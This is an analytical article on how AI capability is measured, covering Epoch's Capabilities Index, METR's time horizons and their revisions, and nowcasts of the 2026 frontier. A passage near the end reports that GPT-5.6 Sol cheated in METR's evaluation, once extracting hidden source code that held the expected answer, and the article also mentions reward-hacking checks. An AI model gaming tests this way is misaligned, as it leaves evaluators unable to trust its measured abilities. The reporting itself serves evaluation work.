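An index reflects only the tests that go into it. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It leaves out benchmarks that rank models by pairwise votes, because they don't produce a score between 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leaned toward mathematics and reasoning.

Many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions, so the ECI treats each benchmark as a single question with partial credit. Splitting a benchmark in half would therefore roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 already count as separate benchmarks.

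Of the 59 benchmarks in September, 14 rely on scores from developers, who may report only their best results. Nearly all of these 14 are old tests, such as HellaSwag and MMLU, which the index uses mainly to place models from 2023 and 2024. Epoch runs another 13 itself and takes scores for the other 32 from outside leaderboards, which generally publish results whether or not they are favorable to the developer.

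A harder problem is that developers can train their models to do well on well-known tests. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far their models are behind the frontier. Even so, the index can correct for a developer's choice of tests. In September, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 on the ECI, close to GPT-5 at 150, and CAISI had also judged the two models to be similar. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the models DeepSeek had compared it with, were well ahead at 155.0 and 156.5. Some of CAISI's tests are also in the ECI, so the two results aren't fully independent, but Epoch reached the same conclusion without access to CAISI's private benchmarks.

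Readers who distrust the choice of benchmarks can refit the index with a different set, since Epoch publishes the code. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an Epoch employee described plans to let users pick their own subset of benchmarks. Anthropic already fits a version of the index for its own models. The most informative experiment for two closely ranked models is to refit the index without the tests on which they differ most. If the order reverses, the general index does not establish which model is better, and scores on the tests closest to the intended work are a better guide.

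## Measuring task length, and how METR's estimates have changed

The ECI's units have no meaning outside the index, whereas METR expresses a model's time horizon in minutes and hours of human work. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. People grasp these units at once but often misread them as the time the model spends working. When the model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the person.

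METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025. METR had noticed that AI agents often had the skills and knowledge for each step of a task but struggled to string many steps together. The first results showed the frontier horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR has since changed its set of tasks twice and corrected one statistical mistake.

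### Timing people

For most tasks, METR times hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. In the original study, they were paid extra for speed or success, according to a review of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached eight hours.

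METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR says that ordinary averages would make its times about 25% longer overall. When there is no reliable human time, METR uses an expert's figure instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

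The people start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. A task has to be one connected piece of work, so METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

### From pass rates to a horizon

A model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check for reward hacking and re-score the affected runs. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. Written without logarithms, it is

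success probability = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, because the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^β. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which (*h*/*t*)^β = 4:

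80% horizon = *h* / 4^(1/β)

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). With a slope of 0.8, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 137 / 4^1.25 = 137 / 5.66, or 24 minutes. The published 25 minutes corresponds to a slope of about 0.815, which would give GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

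Both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. Better results on very long tasks can lower it by flattening the curve. The formula would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but METR considers such figures meaningless with its current tasks. A sound estimate would need around 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

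The even chance of success at a model's horizon is an average over tasks. METR reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. Of the sets of repeated runs, 83% were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts at the same task were independent. The precision of a horizon, like that of a benchmark score, therefore depends mostly on the number of different tasks.

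METR partly accounts for this by grouping similar tasks into families. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To calculate its 95% intervals, METR refits the curve to many resampled versions of the data, drawing families first, then tasks, then attempts.

### January 2026: a larger set of tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its estimates with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and revised the definition or human completion time of 53 others. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different testing software and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. These seven models have figures in both versions of its published comparison, with 95% intervals in brackets.

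| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
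| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Six of the seven new figures are inside the old intervals, and the figure for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is just outside. But the estimates fell for both models from 2023 and rose for all five from 2025, which random error would be unlikely to produce. The new software doesn't explain this pattern, because METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems and got similar horizons: 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3.

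METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The revision therefore changed the mix of tasks, and version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity from version 1.0. Growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 16-fold using version 1.0 figures for both models and 59-fold using version 1.1 figures. Comparing GPT-4's old figure of 8.5 minutes with GPT-5's new figure of 214 minutes gives 25-fold growth instead.

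The added long tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reports METR's first estimate for that model, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not believe the upper end of that interval and attributed it to a shortage of long tasks. In version 1.1, the upper end is about 12 hours.

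Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This makes growth 26% faster, because the growth rate is inversely proportional to the doubling time and 165.3/130.8 is 1.26. METR described progress as 20% more rapid, but that figure is the reduction in the doubling time, which is 21% before rounding. Under the new estimate, the horizon doubled 2.8 times a year instead of 2.2, so it grew by a factor of 6.9 each year instead of 4.6.

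Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. This is only limited confirmation of the earlier estimate, because METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and reused their old horizons, so the two long trends share their earliest points. The new estimates are lower for GPT-4, in the middle of the trend, and higher for the latest models, at the end, so the trend curves upward but its overall slope changes little. The new data fit a straight line slightly less well, as they would if growth had sped up partway.

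### March 2026: a mistake in the curve fitting

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February, with a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. On 3 March it corrected a mistake that had affected every model's estimates. The fitting procedure used regularization, which penalizes extreme values. The penalty grew with the square of the slope, so it made every curve flatter than the data warranted.

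Flattening the curve lengthens the estimated 50% horizon for strong models and shortens it for weak ones. Most of the tasks are shorter than Opus 4.6's horizon, and the curve has to match its high success rate on them, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a shorter length. The 80% horizons were generally too low for all models.

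The correction reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon to about 1 hour 10 minutes. Under the formula for the 80% horizon, these changes imply a steeper curve, with a slope of 0.60 instead of 0.53. METR puts the largest reduction for any recent model at 20%.

The correction left most of the uncertainty in place. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published two days later, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. No task in METR's suite was longer than 30 hours, so the top of that interval is well beyond anything METR had tested. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated.

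### How much other choices matter

Later in March, a METR researcher worked out how far other defensible choices would have moved the results.

| Choice | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | – |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | Mostly within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
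| Allowing for noise in human times | About 30% lower for the best models (range 0–60%) | About 20% higher (range 0–50%) |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Little change |

Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and these failures strongly affect the fitted logistic curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person a few seconds, so a failure there adds heavily to the log loss, which the fit minimizes. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success adds ten times as much loss as a failure where it predicts 50% (ln 1,000 is 6.9 and ln 2 is 0.69). The fit reduces this loss by flattening the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

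To measure the effect, the researcher counted every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

The researcher also compared about a dozen kinds of curve by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions. METR's figures imply that this would put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

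Only 34 of the 228 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. On four of the RE-Bench tasks, success rates rose from between 0% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6.

Either leaked answers or a real improvement would produce this pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them, and Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at this kind of optimization problem elsewhere. METR suspects that the gap mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. That is probably right, and it means that a handful of tasks, all of one type, accounted for nearly five hours of the best model's published horizon.

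### Errors in the human times

METR's intervals don't account for error in the human time for each task. METR compared people who did the same task and found that 80% of individual times were within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length. For expert estimates, the factor was 4. Averaging four successful attempts reduces a factor of 3 to about 1.7, but long tasks rarely have even one successful attempt. In version 1.1, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured time.

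Random errors in experts' estimates of task length raise the measured horizons of the best models. Suppose a suite contains many tasks that take eight hours, and experts guess too high for some and too low for others. Some of these tasks will then be labeled "16 hours", and a model that solves them will seem to have solved 16-hour tasks.

METR tried to estimate the size of this bias by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how much the estimated horizons rose, and extrapolating backward to a suite with no error. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes but hardly changed the estimates for models before Opus 4.5. The method is very rough, since adding a realistic amount of error sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

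Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, making the estimates too low. If a task takes most people ten hours and they have to stop after eight, only the fastest will finish, and the recorded time will be too short. METR excluded failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026), ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. Applying that increase to the 7 hours 38 minutes would give about 10 to 11 hours, not far below the initial estimate for Opus 4.6. The two adjustments come from separate analyses, so it may be luck that they nearly cancel out.

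| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First published, with the fitting mistake | 14 h 30 min |
| Corrected | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for random error in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for random error | 5 h 20 min |

All of these figures are within the interval Cotra gives, though the last is only just inside it. The highest is 2.7 times the lowest, even though all of them are for the same model.

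ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, which made the intervals for the horizons 14% wider. That is a modest change given how rough the times are, because random errors in different tasks partly cancel. Shared errors don't cancel, so if the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than the typical professional, by as much as individuals usually differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. METR accepts that its choice of people matters, and says top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be quicker.

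Using only measured times would avoid relying on experts' guesses but leave too few tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, tried this on a different collection of tasks. Most horizons became slightly shorter and the doubling time became longer, but so few tasks remained that the estimates were too noisy to support a conclusion.

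### Where human time is a poor guide to difficulty

A second problem, which perfect human times would not fix, is that METR's formula assumes each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks. They used item response theory, as the ECI does, to estimate from the models' results how hard each task is for an AI. They then fitted a flexible curve (a spline) to show how this difficulty changes with human time.

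The difficulty of a task for an AI rises fairly steadily with the time it takes a person over most of the range, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their two versions on task families they had left out of the fit. Both versions did better than METR's best version on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

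January's largest revision cut the horizon for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by more than half, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Both figures are in the flat region, where a small change in success rates changes the horizon a lot, so the revision probably made little difference to the estimate of what the model could do.

The flat region is also a reason for caution about growth since 2023. The frontier passed through it in 2023 and 2024, when doublings were easier to achieve, and a trend line that starts there treats those doublings the same as later ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth is exponential. Neither their fit nor METR's uses release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

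### November 2026: week-long tasks

By spring, version 1.1 could no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The replacement came on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the open-ended tasks test judgment, and models did much worse on those. The update also includes robustness checks, with appendices on how METR set the human times and on diagnostics for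 the horizons. Critics of version 1.1 had mostly had to produce this kind of material themselves.

Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A work week is too rough an estimate for ranking Astra against its rivals, and a more exact figure might not help. A main author on METR's original paper has written that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Time estimates for long tasks also depend more on experts' guesses. If the guesses for the new tasks are as rough as those for the old ones, a task labeled 40 hours could easily take a person anywhere from 10 to 160 hours.

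The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the version 1.1 estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It can't be read as a slowdown or a speed-up without knowing which models the trend line starts from. The starting date also mattered for chip sales, where moving it explained most of an apparent slowdown.

### Why the trend holds up better than the horizons

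The growth rate has proved much more robust than any single horizon, mostly for arithmetic reasons. The horizon doubled 8.0 times between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023) and Opus 4.6 (first estimated at 14.5 hours, February 2026). The March correction cut Opus 4.6's figure by 17%, only a quarter of a doubling. With GPT-4's figure held fixed, the number of doublings falls to 7.7 and the average doubling time rises by less than 4%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time at all. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

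Fast recent growth doesn't depend on the flat region either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of an hour. Opus 4.6, released just under a year later, had a horizon of 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of 3.2 months. With the table's lowest figure for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time is 4.7 months. Even this pessimistic estimate, which uses only two models, is shorter than the long-run doubling time of six or seven months.

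Errors that grow with task length could still distort the trend. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so a consistent error in their estimates would lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. If the estimates for long tasks were double the true times and those for hour-long tasks were right, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 6 hours and the doubling time would be 4.4 months instead of 3.2. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the times for those tasks too short and mean that growth is faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this, which would show who attempted each task.

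The period used to fit the trend makes a bigger difference than any of these corrections. In January, when Opus 4.5 led with about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for faster growth and forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The work week that Faisal reports for November is at the edge of that range. The task suite has changed since Cotra's forecast, so the comparison is loose, but growth in 2026 was evidently faster than the trend since 2019.

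Uncertainty about the current horizon affects forecasts less than uncertainty about its growth rate. When METR introduced the measure, it extrapolated the long-run trend and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Reaching that from 40 hours takes about two doublings, or about seven months at the latest rate and thirteen at the rate since 2019. If the true horizon today were 20 hours instead of 40, reaching one working month would take 3.6 months longer at the latest rate.

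## Estimating today's frontier before full results arrive

METR published the first results from its new tasks on 20 November, 78 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who wanted to know in October how capable the best public models were had to estimate this from partial evidence. Economists, who wait months for complete GDP figures, call this a nowcast, an estimate of a current value made before the full measurement arrives.

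A nowcast of the AI frontier takes six steps:

1. List the models that have come out since the last full measurement, with their release dates.
2. Collect the best early scores for each one, ignoring saturated tests.
3. Use those scores to predict the missing measures, such as an index value or a time horizon.
4. If a new model has no useful scores yet, project the recent trend over the gap.
5. State a range, based on how far off the same method has been before.
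6. Record the estimate with its date and the vintage of the data, and score it when the full results arrive.

The list of releases comes first because the public frontier moves only when a developer releases a model. A trend line keeps rising through a month with no releases, even though the best publicly available model stays the same.

Astra's launch is a good case for the next two steps. OpenAI announced 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, and scores that close to the ceiling give little more than a lower bound. A less prominent result was more useful. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%. As odds of success, that is 2.65 to 1 against 1.92 to 1, and the ECI's formula converts the ratio into a gap in capability:

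gap = ln(2.65/1.92) / slope = 0.32 / slope

The gap between Astra and Sol is 1.5 points with a slope of 0.21 (Epoch's value for ARC-AGI) and 4.1 points with a slope of 0.08 (its value for WeirdML). Sol was at 161.1, so the launch-day estimate for Astra would have been between 162.6 and 165.1. Epoch's first published value was 166, which is reasonably close to that range given that the estimate relies on a single test and a guessed slope. But on release day, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra level with Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, so a nowcast from that index alone would have shown no advance.

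### How long the results take

Epoch AI had an index value for Astra in the month the model came out. Time horizon estimates usually take longer to appear. The table combines METR's log of updates with the release dates in Epoch AI's list of models.

| Model | Released | Horizon published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 3 Feb 2026 | 77 |
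| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 4 Feb 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 36 |

The median delay between a model's release and METR's published estimate is about 30 days, and the longest is 11 weeks. In 2025 METR was sometimes much faster, publishing a time horizon for o3 on the day of its release and one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the day after its release. METR must have started evaluating those models before release, because an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. It first has to set up access, choose a scaffold and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. The roughly 1,000 runs that follow could in theory finish in a day, but software failures and faulty tasks often force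 restarts, and reviewers then have to check suspicious runs.

The table includes only measurements that METR finished, which makes the wait look shorter than it is. On 8 May, METR listed three recent models that had no horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. They had been out for 15 to 22 days. The median rises to 36 days if these three are counted as delays of at least that long, using the method medical statisticians apply to patients who are still alive when a trial ends. METR also warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

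An evaluation can also finish without producing a usable number. METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, two weeks before the release date in Epoch's list. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs where the model cheated.

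| Cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, so it had to make a nowcast itself. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research.

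### From an index value to a time horizon

When a model has an index value but no horizon, the first can predict the second. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their raw capability scores to the logarithm of METR's horizons. They used about 60% of the models that had both figures and kept the rest to check the fit:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × raw capability − 4.58)

GPT-5 has a raw capability of 2.65, so its predicted horizon is exp(5.20), or 181 minutes. On the ECI's scale, where GPT-5 is at 150, the same line is approximately

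horizon in hours = 3 × 2^((ECI − 150)/4.5)

Each 4.5 points doubles the horizon, which is close to the 5 points in Epoch AI's rule of thumb.

The line accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 62% across the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models, and so few points are easy to fit closely. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than guessing the average horizon every time.

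Five of the models show how large the errors are. METR's figures here are from version 1.0, which was current when Ho and colleagues did their work.

| Model | Raw capability | Predicted (minutes) | METR (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 |

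The typical error is a factor of about 1.5, and the largest is a factor of 2. The error for a new model would probably be larger, since some of these five models were presumably used to fit the line.

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the data, so every prediction for a model released since then is an extrapolation. Small uncertainties in the slope matter more the further a prediction extends beyond GPT-5. The table shows how the predictions change if the true doubling step is 4 or 5.5 points instead of 4.5.

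| ECI | Doubling every 5.5 points | Every 4.5 points | Every 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (GPT-5) | 3 h | 3 h | 3 h |
| 155 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 5.6 h | 6.5 h | 7.1 h |
| 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 23 h | 35 h | 48 h |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, as reported) | 62 h | 121 h | 192 h |

METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, nearly twice the predicted 6.5 hours. But the prediction is within METR's interval and close to the 7 hours 11 minutes Opus 4.6 gets on private tasks alone. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the line gives about 16 hours, much closer to METR's figure of 11.3 hours than to its figure of 270 hours.

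For Astra, the uncertainty has three main sources. The line could be off by a factor of 2 either way at 90% confidence, uncertainty in the slope adds a factor of 1.5, and an error of 3 points in the index adds another 1.6. If these errors are independent, they combine to a factor of 2.5, so the nowcast of 35 hours has a range of 14 to 90. The same calculation for Fable 5.2 gives 120 hours, with a range of 45 to 330. The work week that journalists reported for Astra in November is near the middle of Astra's range. This gives the estimate some support, although the reported figure is rough and comes from different tasks.

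Refitting the line with newer horizons would be of limited help because the horizons that would extend it are the least reliable, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. The conversion also applies only to the kinds of software task that METR uses. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

### A nowcast for November 2026

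Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave the September figures: 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch puts the pace of the frontier at 14 points a year since September 2024. Joining the first and last record-setting models in its table (o1-mini at 136.6 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5) gives 15. The next leading model was Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), 67 days after Astra:

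166 + 15 × 67/365 ≈ 169

The same table can be used to estimate the range. Twelve models set a new record between o1-mini and Fable 5. Predicting each record by adding 14 points a year to the previous one gives a typical error of 1.5 points. The largest error was for o1, which scored 2.4 points above the prediction. The method would also have predicted 165.8 for Astra, which is almost exactly right. Doubling the typical error gives a range of 166 to 172 for November. This test somewhat favors the method, because the trend comes from the same data and the scores in the table had benefited from months of later results.

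Globaia's chart of Epoch's data put Fable 5.2 at 174. Epoch's page on an older model, *Claude Opus 4.5*, gave 173 as the best score of any model in mid-November. The page doesn't name the top model, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) confirms that those two models top the index. The true value was therefore 4 or 5 points above the nowcast and outside its range. That gap is about four months of progress at the usual pace.

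One possible reason is that the scale moved. Epoch's November page has values for four models that also appear in its September table.

| Model | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 148 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 152 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 153 |

The four models' scores rose by about a point on average. If Astra's rose by the same amount, revision accounts for about a fifth of the miss. It could account for more, because Epoch fixes GPT-5's score at 150, and stretching the scale would barely move the four models, which score close to that. For revision to account for the whole miss, every gap above GPT-5 would need to have grown by a quarter. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 would then have grown by only 0.7 points, which rounding could hide. Comparing Astra's September and November scores would show how much of the miss came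 from revision.

Measurement error may also explain the miss. Fable 5's 90% interval extended about 3 points in each direction. If Astra and Fable 5.2 had similar and independent errors, and releases are as uneven as they were before, the miss is about one and a half standard errors, which is not very unusual. But models share some errors, which cancel when their scores are compared, so this calculation probably understates how surprising the miss was.

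The choice of starting point may have contributed too. Lee reports that Astra led in mathematics, with a sub-index of 170, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. If Epoch has added more coding tests since September, they would have favored Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1.

Or Fable 5.2 may simply be a large improvement. It is about 10 points above Fable 5.1, which came out only ten weeks earlier.

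A steady increase in the pace of progress is the hardest explanation to defend. The frontier rose from 166 to 174 in 67 days, a rate of 44 points a year, which is three times the earlier rate. Even if the pace had doubled on the day Astra came out, the frontier would have reached only about 171 in that time.

### Faster progress, or one big release?

Putting every model on the same vintage of the index removes most of the effect of revisions. Separating a faster trend from a single large step takes more releases. These are the values to expect in early February 2027, three months after Fable 5.2:

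| What happened in November | Best index in February |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2's first value was too high, and the old trend continues | 172 |
| Fable 5.2 was one large step, and the old pace resumes | 177–178 |
| The pace has doubled | 181 |

The last two differ by about 3.5 points, hardly more than the margin of error on one model. New records have come every 53 days on average, so only one or two may arrive by then.

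With a longer series, forecasters can test which curve predicts best. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 for four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each. One was a single straight line, one used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and one allowed a straight line to bend. The other five grew steeper over time, and the most extreme reached infinity at a finite date.

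A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a stiff one, even when it predicts worse, so Epoch judged the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it used expanding-window validation: it fitted each curve to models up to June 2024, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the fit and predicted again, repeating this until no models were left to add. Epoch mainly compared the curves by the size of their errors over the following six months.

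The evidence for acceleration was strong on three of the four measures. The best predictor overall was the pair of lines that fitted reasoning models and other models separately. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the study doesn't establish a precise growth rate. No one could have fitted the pair of lines in mid-2024, because there were no reasoning models yet.

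Epoch also dropped individual models to see whether any single release changed the ranking of the curves. It then smoothed the steps between records, so that more frequent launches wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in both checks.

The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted best. On that benchmark, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

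Estimates of when progress sped up, and by how much, depend on the method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the ECI rose by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's horizon rose by 40% in October 2024. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 raw units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points. But the first reasoning models didn't appear until September. The April estimates are probably early because they fit two lines that meet. If scores jump in September, the steeper line has to start earlier to reach the new level.

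Ho and colleagues also tested how soon their method would detect a new acceleration. They simulated a world in which benchmarks get harder at a steady rate and the models' pace of improvement suddenly doubles. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months when every model had sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated.

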